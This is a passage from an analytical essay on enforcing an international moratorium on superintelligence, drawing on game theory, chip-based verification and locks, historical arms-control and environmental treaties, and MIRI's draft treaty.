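Schelling observes that a president negotiating under a law that only Congress can change has a firmer position than one who is free to concede. He adds that public opinion may bind democratic and totalitarian governments to different degrees. The same is probably true of statutes. Foreigners can watch a bill to repeal an American law move through committees, but they would have little warning if the Chinese leadership decided to ignore one of its own laws.

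Governments can also let somebody else decide whether to punish a breach. This works in insurance. A driver who threatens to sue over a small accident may be bluffing, but an insurer is more likely to follow through because it has a reputation to protect in thousands of other cases. Similarly, an international agency whose only job was to enforce the moratorium would have less reason than any member state to overlook a breach.

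Members still have to pay for an enforcement agency. McEvoy (2008) reports experiments in which coalition members could break their commitments and had to finance enforcement themselves. They provided less of the shared good, partly because a stable coalition then needed more members and partly because many did not comply. Provision rose significantly when the rules required everybody to join. Members can also disable an agency by blocking appointments. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges.

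Automatic penalties would leave less room for such manoeuvres. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes a consortium of developers that share their models. Before each large training run, a member would publish a cryptographic commitment to its plan, which, like a sealed envelope, would hide the plan and prevent later changes to it. A member that departed from its plan would lose access to the shared models within 72 hours of a verified breach. The speed is appealing, but the 72 hours would start only after verification, which governments would fight over. The commitments also wouldn't reveal anything about runs that members never registered.

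### How large a deposit would have to be

A state can back its promise with a deposit. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, writes that enforcement must be severe enough to deter violations and credible enough that states expect it to be imposed. Deposits help make enforcement credible because the holder already has the money and doesn't have to collect a fine from an unwilling state.

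Suppose a state would gain G by defecting, the chance of detection is d, and it loses the sum S if caught. The deposit deters defection if

d × S ≥ G

If a state would gain $500 billion (G) by defecting and has a 50% chance (d) of being detected, the penalty S must be at least $1 trillion to deter it. This assumes that the state keeps its gain even when caught. If detection also stops the project in time, the state gains only when it escapes notice, so S must instead satisfy d × S ≥ (1 − d) × G.

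| Chance of detection | Deposit if the state keeps its gain | Deposit if detection stops the project |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $556 billion | $56 billion |
| 50% | $1 trillion | $500 billion |
| 20% | $2.5 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 10% | $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion |

Better inspection can therefore greatly reduce the deposit needed, especially if it comes early enough to stop the work. Young assumes that an audit catches a defector 80% of the time. If inspectors audited only half the developers, the chance of detection would fall to 40%, and deterring a state that could keep its gain after being caught would require a deposit of $1.25 trillion.

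The largest powers could afford a trillion-dollar deposit. China, for example, holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves. Deciding who should hold the money is harder. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. This showed that whoever holds a state's money can withhold it, and gave China a reason not to leave a trillion dollars in Western hands. The parties would have to divide the deposits among several neutral holders. They would also have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit, because a rival that stood to collect it would have a reason to make false accusations.

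No deposit would be large enough to deter a state from defecting if it expected superintelligence to give it control over its rivals, since it might also expect to take the money back.

Laboratory results are more encouraging than the trillion-dollar figure. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) had groups decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before contributing to a shared good. If enough people joined, members who contributed as promised got their deposits back. If too few joined, everyone got an immediate refund and could choose whether to contribute.

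When the rules required everyone to join, deposits brought the groups close to the best possible result. When partial membership was enough, deposits worked much less well and sometimes made matters worse. A moratorium on superintelligence needs every capable actor, so the result for full membership is the relevant one. However, the subjects could trust the experimenter to hold the money.

A later study, Cherry and McEvoy's *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (2017), found that deposits helped even when they were too small to deter cheating and when the benefits of cooperation were uncertain. Cherry and McEvoy suggest that paying a deposit helps people coordinate.

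The shopkeepers who are friends show how this could happen. With no deposit, each should close if she thinks the other is more than 50% likely to close. If each would lose a half-point deposit by opening, the threshold falls to 25%. So a deposit far smaller than the possible gain may be enough in a stag hunt, though rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would still need one as large as the gain.

### Locks built into chips

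Some bank vaults have a time lock that the staff cannot open early, so threatening them is pointless. Engineers could try to build something similar into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor inside a tamper-resistant case, which could prove to outsiders what the main chip had done or restrict what it could do.

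This would permit two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips report what they compute, and states respond by other means if someone breaks the limit. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations. Changing their rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or a large majority of the approving states, so a new president could not cancel the arrangement alone.

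Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable than a ruleset, even though a ruleset sounds like the stronger device. They reason that under verification, a state that detects a breach can resume its own work immediately, so the cheater gains little by going first. Under a ruleset, a state that has secretly found a way around the lock can race ahead while its compliant rivals' chips remain restricted.

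Their model gives this a number. Let U be the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. Let p be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first defector wins the race. Losing is worth 0, like catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting if

U × (1 − p) × w < 1

With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, the agreement is stable as long as w is below 74%. If quick detection keeps w at 60%, the left-hand side is 0.81 and defection does not pay. If a secret flaw in the lock raises w to 90%, it is 1.22 and defection does pay. When p is above 1 − 1/U, or one third in this example, defection never pays, whatever w is. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from the inequality.)

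The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If U is 2, w has to stay below 56%, which leaves little room for a head start. The result also depends on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe, though the authors accept that states would probably rather lose to other humans than to AI. If defeat is worth 0.3 and w is 70%, the value of defecting rises from 0.95 to 1.03, which makes a stable agreement unstable.

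Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which a ruleset would be safer. If a few hours of forbidden computing could give a state a decisive advantage, its rivals would have no time to respond, and only a lock could stop it. They did not find this plausible in April 2025, but it may be worth reconsidering now that AI is speeding up AI research. Verification also leaves large numbers of unrestricted chips in place, so a very fast race could follow if the agreement collapsed. In the model, this danger makes defection less attractive, but it would also make any collapse worse.

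Either design requires trust in the chips. One proposal is for rival blocs to each supply one of two processors that check each other's output, so that a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to defeat the system. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of new chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one chip from a doctored batch of 1,000. The chance would be 93% for the 2,700 chips needed to match Kimi K2.5's training run in 100 days. The chips that customers already own have no such processor, so they would need registration and inspection for years, until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

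A ruleset would also give the approving states great power over everyone else's computing. Any one of them could refuse to sign an update, and if the rules expired without a replacement, every chip might shut down. The paper therefore proposes requiring fewer signatures to extend the existing rules than to update them. It also proposes exempting personal devices.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

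A conditional pledge protects a state from stopping alone, but careless wording can make it worthless. If the United States promises to stop once China has stopped, and China promises to stop once the United States has, both can keep their promises without ever stopping.

The usual solution is a single text that takes effect for everyone on the same day, after the last named party has joined. Cherry and McEvoy's agreement worked this way when it required full membership, with refunds if it never started. But the last party can take a long time to join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and nearly three decades later it had still not entered into force.

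Even with a shared starting date, each side in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by breaking the pledge once it applied. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a way around this. Instead of choosing an action directly, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then acts for its owner.

Suppose the rival shopkeepers each submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, close. Otherwise, open." Both shops close without either owner having to go first, and each owner gets 3. If one owner submits anything else, the other program opens its shop, and she gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing her program, so closing becomes an equilibrium even though the payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma.

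The rule is fragile because a single extra space would make the programs different, and both shops would open. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues designed programs that search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, so the texts no longer have to match.

Nobody can read a government's intentions the way they can read a program's code, but chips that run public software are easier to check. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that can prove which version of the rules they are running and that do not share advanced models with chips that cannot. States could extend this so that each side's chips applied a limit only while the other side's chips proved that they were applying it too. But these proofs would cover only the participating chips, and a government might have others in storage.

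### Racing to commit first

Binding commitments can also prevent an agreement. In Schelling's house sale, the seller could make her own bet that she will never accept less than $19,000. If she and the buyer each mail their commitment before receiving the other's, there is no sale, although both would have been happy with any price between the two they committed to.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, extended this worry in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). Whoever commits first can force the others to adapt, so each party has a reason to commit before thinking carefully or even learning what the others want. The parties could end up with hasty, incompatible commitments that nobody can withdraw.

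In moratorium talks, the leading state might bind itself to stop only if it keeps a two-year lead, while the trailing state binds itself to stop only after it has caught up. Each would be trying to get better terms, but if both commitments held, no agreement would be possible. It would be safer to agree on the terms first and bind everybody afterwards. If a state has already committed itself too far, Schelling advises its opponent to help it find an interpretation of the commitment that lets it back down without embarrassment.

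### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests whether voluntary pledges could spread among competing developers. In its model, 100 developers meet in pairs and race for a large prize. Careful developers move at speed 1, while careless ones move at a higher speed, s, but have a probability p of a disaster in which they lose everything.

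Two careful or two careless developers share the prize, but the careless pair reaches it s times as fast and keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Care is therefore better for the pair when p is above 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so developers who copy their most successful peers tend to become careless unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5 and the risk p is between 33% and 78%, most developers choose speed even though everyone would be better off with care.

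The researchers then let developers promise, before each race, to be careful. The promise applied only if both developers made it, and if one broke it, the other could slow that developer down as punishment. Those who refused to promise faced no penalty.

In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most common strategy was a form of conditional pledge, in which developers were careful with partners who had also committed, careless with everyone else, and willing to punish cheats. At higher risks, most developers were careful without any pledge. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, though weaker penalties again worked less well.

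The model supports conditional pledges with penalties, but its reassuring result depends on the assumption that only the careless developer loses in a disaster. An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm careful developers too. The freedom to stay outside the agreement is also an advantage in the model, because it lets developers take risks when the danger is low. A moratorium could not offer that freedom to anyone able to build superintelligence. When a developer who has pledged conditionally meets one who refuses to commit, both race in the model.

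### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The developers in Han and colleagues' study faced a penalty for cheating, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union relied only on one another's promises when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958.

The Soviet Union announced a halt in March of that year, just after finishing a series of tests. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the opening of talks in Geneva on 31 October, if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to the suspension.

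In December 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the American commitment not to test nuclear weapons would expire at the end of the month. The United States would then consider itself free to resume testing, but would give notice first. Eisenhower kept the option of testing, which is the opposite of what Schelling recommends. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that his country would not resume testing unless the Western powers did.

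France had never joined the nuclear testing moratorium. It tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. France was an American ally, so the Soviet government could argue that the Western powers had already broken its condition for not testing. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It tested a bomb two days later and around fifty more in a little over two months, including the largest ever built. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September.

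The three powers had gone almost three years without a nuclear explosion, with only their reputations at stake. That is longer than a pure prisoner's dilemma would predict, and it suggests that each preferred not to test as long as it expected the others to hold back too. But any of them could leave without notice or a formal penalty, and the Soviet Union must have spent months preparing its tests while the halt was still in force.

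The pause also affected the two sides' readiness differently. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place, and that he would not offer another moratorium without inspection. Researchers at an AI company would probably also gradually leave a suspended project, while a government that meant to resume could order its own researchers to stay.

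In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the three governments could not agree on how to inspect for them. France did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

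## Dealing with states that do not sign

France was a free rider on the test moratorium and the 1963 treaty. Staying out of both let it get its bombs, and it still had less fallout in its air because other countries had stopped testing in the atmosphere.

### Why states stay out

There is no world government to make a state join a treaty, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what an agreement can achieve without outside enforcement. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that such an agreement is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

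Suppose a state that restrains itself loses 1 unit of benefit, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, 0.3 units. A state acting alone would lose 0.7 units overall, so none does. Three states acting together would still lose 0.1 units each, but four would gain 0.2 units each.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Does it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0 | Yes |
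| 4 | 0.2 | 0, because the other three give up | No |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.2, because the other four carry on | Yes |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7, because the other nine carry on | Yes |

When a state's restraint costs it 1 and gives every state, itself included, 0.3, only a coalition of four is stable, however many states exist. With 100 states, universal restraint would be worth 29 to each, but the stable coalition gives each of its four members 0.2 and each of the 96 outsiders 1.2. If a state's restraint gave every state only 0.03, the stable coalition would grow to 34 members, but each would gain just 0.02.

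Barrett concluded that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. Harstad (2024) writes in *On International Cooperation* that at most three countries take part in another common version of the theory.

Harsher punishment of members who cheat does not deter states from staying out, because a state can avoid the punishment by never joining. Barrett (1998) concludes that cooperation is limited by how well states can deter free riders, rather than by how well they can enforce compliance. A large deposit has the same weakness, since it gives a hesitant state another reason to stay out.

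Osmani and Tol point out that the theory cannot explain agreements with very high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Harstad suggests that the length of an agreement may be part of the explanation. Under short climate agreements, countries invest less in green technology, because those that have already invested get tighter limits at the next negotiation. A small coalition may still choose a short agreement in the hope of gaining members later. A state that stays out then has less to free ride on, so more states join. Parties to an AI moratorium could likewise renew it yearly until the important states had joined, though a one-year halt would encourage companies to keep their teams and data centres ready to restart.

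### When one outsider can spoil the whole benefit

If nine of ten capable states refrained from building superintelligence, their restraint might achieve almost nothing. Suppose refraining still lowers a state's payoff by 1, but each of the ten gains 3 if all of them refrain and nothing if any one does not. This is a ten-player stag hunt with two stable outcomes. The full coalition is stable because each member ends up with 2 and would get 0 by leaving, so free riding no longer benefits anyone. A world in which nobody refrains is also stable, because a state that refrained alone would lose 1 and gain nothing.

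Eradicating a disease has the same structure, and Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* (2003) shows why coordination can still fail. A disease dies out in a country once the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, R is about 6, so the share is about 83%. The disease disappears from the world only when every country reaches that share. Once the others have, the last country has less reason to do so, because fewer infections arrive from abroad.

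Suppose the final vaccination campaign costs the last country 1 and saves each of ten countries, including itself, 0.6 in illness and future vaccines. Together the ten countries would gain 5, but the last country would lose 0.4, so it won't run the campaign unless the others pay.

The last state still building superintelligence would be in a similar position. In the earlier example of two equal states, it would stop only if it thought a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. The other states' level of fear would not affect its decision.

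Some states might want to comply but be unable to. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) explains that some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help, and that finding the money was hard even though the world gained more than 400 times what it spent. In the first seven years, donors gave a total of less than $200,000 a year in cash. A government that can't tell what its own data centres are running would need foreign inspectors and engineers, and richer states may not pay for them promptly.

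### Four ways to change an outsider's choice

A treaty can set an entry-into-force threshold, so that it takes effect only after enough states have joined. Suppose the treaty in the first example requires all ten states. If one stays out, the treaty never takes effect and that state gets 0 instead of 2.7, so it does better to join and get 2. But it may expect the other nine to drop the condition, because they would gain 1.7 each by going ahead without it. With superintelligence, their threat not to go ahead is easier to believe, because nine states would gain little from halting while the tenth carried on. However, any state whose membership is required can then block the treaty, as has happened with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

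Members can also refuse to trade with outsiders. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) found that this produces a coordination game at best. Suppose trade between any two of the ten states is worth 0.2 to each. A state that joins loses its trade with outsiders, and a state that stays out loses its trade with members. A state does better to join once seven of the other nine have joined, and to stay out if only six have. The founders therefore have to get past this tipping point, which should be easier if they include the two largest economies.

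Shared benefits make membership attractive in itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted a treaty against superintelligence, suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses and helping poorer members with the costs. This works only for benefits that members can withhold, and outsiders can already download very capable open-weight models.

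Denying a state the inputs for AI training can work even if nobody can persuade its government to sign. Without advanced chips, it cannot train a very large model. But members have to control nearly all the suppliers, and non-signatories that already have chips can keep using them.

### Buying off a laggard with technology

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines when the leader in a race can persuade a laggard to drop out by sharing technology with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not making weapons.

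In one model, two states do research in rounds. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and has a small chance of also bringing transformative AI, which wins the race for the state that discovers it. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. The states can make a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both return to competing permanently.

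The deal holds only if both states prefer it to the race. The laggard gets the leader's older technology for free, saves its research budget and suffers fewer accidents, but it gives up its own discoveries and its chance of winning. The leader gives up exclusive use of its older discoveries, but it is certain to win and also suffers fewer accidents. As the gap between the two states widens, the laggard becomes more willing to accept the deal and the leader becomes less willing.

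In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, the deal holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard would rather race because it might win, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its technology because it will probably win anyway. They call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary advances are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. If those advances are worth less, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because a laggard that far behind takes the deal or gives up, but if they are worth too much, no gap prevents one.

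Surprisingly, higher stakes can help the leader and the laggard reach a deal. In the same case, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per round. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the laggard would accept however large the gap between them, but the leader would have so little to fear that it would never share.

Offering a laggard cash to stop its research is sometimes less reliable than offering it technology. A laggard that takes cash and stops falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to honor the deal. Stafford and Trager also find that, for some parameter values, a deal can survive when one side cannot see whether the other is cheating.

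In their proposal, though, the leader goes on to build transformative AI and compensates the laggard for letting it. In a moratorium the leader would stop too, so the laggard would need less compensation. But the leader could share only permitted technology, and much of that would also help to build forbidden systems. China may also be too close behind the leader to accept a laggard's terms, and would probably want to be treated as an equal.

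### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, 24 countries agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations later ratified the agreement, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

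The negotiators used all four methods. The protocol took effect only after eleven states that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling to them, which was both a trade penalty and a denial of inputs. *Earth stewardship* attributes part of the protocol's success to the threat of such restrictions. Developing countries got ten extra years, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. It is difficult to say which method mattered most, and all of them were easier to apply because companies were finding affordable substitutes.

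Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol did not prevent cheating. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which factories had used to make insulating foam, had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

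The Montreal Protocol survived because a few years of extra CFC-11 only delay the ozone layer's recovery, so members had time to find the source and stop it. The gas also drifted to other countries, where instruments detected it, whereas a secret training run would give off nothing so distinctive.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states might soon grow rapidly. There are nine today, although about 40 countries have the means to build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 probably helped keep the number low. It allowed five states to keep their weapons for the time being and promised the others help with civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to have nuclear weapons.

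The first American and Soviet proposals dealt only with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots, and some were close enough to a bomb for their objections to count. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect. They acknowledge that Swango doubts there was a bargain at all, since the United States had not committed to helping members and did help some non-members. The evidence on civilian nuclear assistance is also mixed. Some studies find that states which receive it are more likely to seek weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

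India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, after which most suppliers required their customers to accept non-proliferation agreements. But in 2008 the main suppliers exempted India, which could then buy reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs. Other countries outside the treaty could reasonably conclude that a large enough country only has to wait for an exemption. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

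| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | AI moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider keeps | Cheap refrigerants | The option of a bomb | A chance to build superintelligence first |
| What members can withhold | CFCs and trade | Reactors, fuel and expertise | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| What one breach does | Delays recovery | Adds a nuclear-armed state | May defeat the whole purpose |

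AI resembles CFCs in that private companies make it for ordinary customers and a few firms control the main supplies. But it is closer to nuclear technology in what a defector hopes to gain and in how much the peaceful and dangerous versions have in common. The world has lived with four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT for two decades, but a moratorium on superintelligence would fail if even one state outside it built a superintelligence.

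### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have written a treaty with this stricter standard in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. They start from the view that AI developers are not on course to learn how to control superintelligence before somebody builds it.

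One proposed agreement would require both the United States and China to join. They would form the first Executive Council, in which each could veto changes, and would recruit as many other countries as possible. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through a separate arrangement. The proposal suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

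| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

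These limits are very low. Training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much compute as the upper limit allows, and a run at that limit would cost only about $2 million at the prices used earlier for Kimi K2.5. Exceptions are possible for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the upper limit, so a small unmonitored cluster should pose little danger for now. To keep small clusters from becoming more dangerous, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues fear that governments would otherwise eventually have to monitor home computers.

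Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the coalition could withdraw that access too. Nobody in a member state could fund, teach or otherwise assist forbidden research abroad. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage or military action against such a project anywhere.

A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. This requirement is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a government that leaves to race ahead on AI would be unlikely to give up the chips it needs, so the clause works only if other states can force it to comply or have already installed remote shut-off switches. The draft lists such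 switches among the methods for checking how chips are used, but does not require them.

One proposed route has six stages. In the first, the United States and China issue a joint declaration and start tracking chips. In the second, they open secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth, the treaty takes effect. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then, if that succeeds, building superintelligence. The alert channel that Trump and Xi set up in September belongs to the second stage, but the two countries have not announced the disclosures that go with it.

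Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, companies and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computing, although the team thinks a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. Leaving chips in existence shortens the time a defector would need to build powerful AI, and the limits would fail if someone found a way to build it with far less compute.

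They thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. That was a year ago, and one of its assumptions now looks doubtful. The draft mainly controls training, and its commentary says that models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI much simply by being run. It adds that if AI can do much of the research, governments would need more intrusive controls on what existing models do. Anthropic's recent filing and METR's investigation of the company suggest that AI can now do that much.

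### When the cautious stop and the reckless continue

A moratorium that only some states join could make matters worse. Suppose five equally capable states are racing. Four are careful, and a win by any one of them would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe. The fifth is careless, and its win would carry a 30% risk. The overall risk is 10%. If the four careful states stop and nothing holds back the fifth, the risk rises to 30%. Stopping reduces the risk only if the four also keep the fifth's chance of ever succeeding below one third.

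Careless states are also the most likely to stay out, for the same reason that the most optimistic actor is the one who goes ahead in the unilateralist's curse. MIRI adds that researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, and that companies there could undercut companies bound by it.

MIRI's main reply is that states outside the agreement would lack chips. Suppose such a state has 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a forbidden system needs 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. At 25% utilisation, training would take 64 years. If better methods cut the compute required threefold each year, a 100-day run would be possible after about five years. If the research restrictions slowed that rate to 1.7-fold a year, it would be possible after about ten. The 5 × 10^27 figure is a guess, and a lower one would shorten all these times, but the example supports MIRI's claim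 that a state with few chips would need many years.

MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, discouraging them from travelling to hostile states, and banning imports of AI services from states outside the agreement. These measures would probably slow a project abroad, but a few determined experts could still leave.

The reply about chips fails if a country outside the agreement already has many of them, so MIRI considers it vital that every country with a large stock join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

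### What chip export controls have done so far

The United States has been trying to deny China advanced chips since October 2022, though not consistently. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier rules, then reversed itself that summer. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened access again.

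The controls seem to have limited China's computing power more than they have held back its models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has a small fraction of the capacity of the largest American one, yet Moonshot's best open model is only about three months behind the publicly available closed models. Scher and colleagues' figure is six months, but it measures something different. Nobody knows how close Chinese companies would be if they had been able to buy freely.

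Chinese developers have managed with fewer chips partly by learning from the leading developers. A state outside a moratorium could not do this above the moratorium's limit, because the leaders would have stopped there. The same chip shortage should therefore slow that state more than it has slowed China. But export controls have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips, and if it stayed out of a moratorium, it could eventually sell them to other states that had not signed.

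If China joined, the draft agreement would reverse much of current American export policy. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, as long as inspectors tracked the chips. This would give China a strong reason to join, but it would be hard for Washington to concede. Sales of chip-making equipment would still need the consent of both governments, so the United States could keep withholding it.

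## Detecting a secret advance in time

When the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, the Soviet Union was already breaking it. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept its official records. Soviet leaders had recently created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that openly made medicines while secretly developing anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

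The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no outsiders could visit the laboratory to check.

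The other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention got their first detailed account of the secret Soviet programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The ban had been in effect for more than 14 years. Former participants in the Soviet programme later said they had assumed that the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Without inspections, a state that complies with a ban has no good way to prove it.

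The world survived this delay, but a moratorium on superintelligence might not survive a similar one. A breakout is a secret advance that succeeds before the other parties can respond, and the response window is the time they have to detect it and respond. If a secret project needs 12 months and its rivals need two months to restart their own work, inspectors have ten months to find it. Complete proof in the eleventh month would come too late, while a fairly reliable report after three months would leave seven months to check it.

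### What inspectors can check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research before use. They were still fairly hopeful, because letting inspectors into a building can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

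| What inspectors check | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Tracking from the factory to the data centre | Feasible now if the chipmakers' governments take part |
| Existing chips | Declarations, sales records and counts on site | Feasible now with access, but some chips have no known owner |
| Data centres | Satellite images and visits | Feasible now for large sites |
| Power | Data from the grid and from meters | Feasible where utilities cooperate |
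| Training records | Logs, with inspectors re-running a sample | Needs development and testing |
| Staff | Interviews, whistleblowers and resident auditors | Feasible now, with precedents in other fields |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, agree that new chips are manageable. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few factories that make them.

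Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest but would still have around a million unaccounted for. That is about four times as many as a 100-day training run matching Grok 4 would need, though most of their owners presumably have nothing to hide. Inspectors would need to do this search only once, because if every new chip then goes to a monitored site, the number outside the system can only fall.

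Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. In one test, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site could match Kimi K2.5's training run in about a month, so satellites alone could not enforce a limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. As training takes less compute, the limit will fall further below what satellites can detect.

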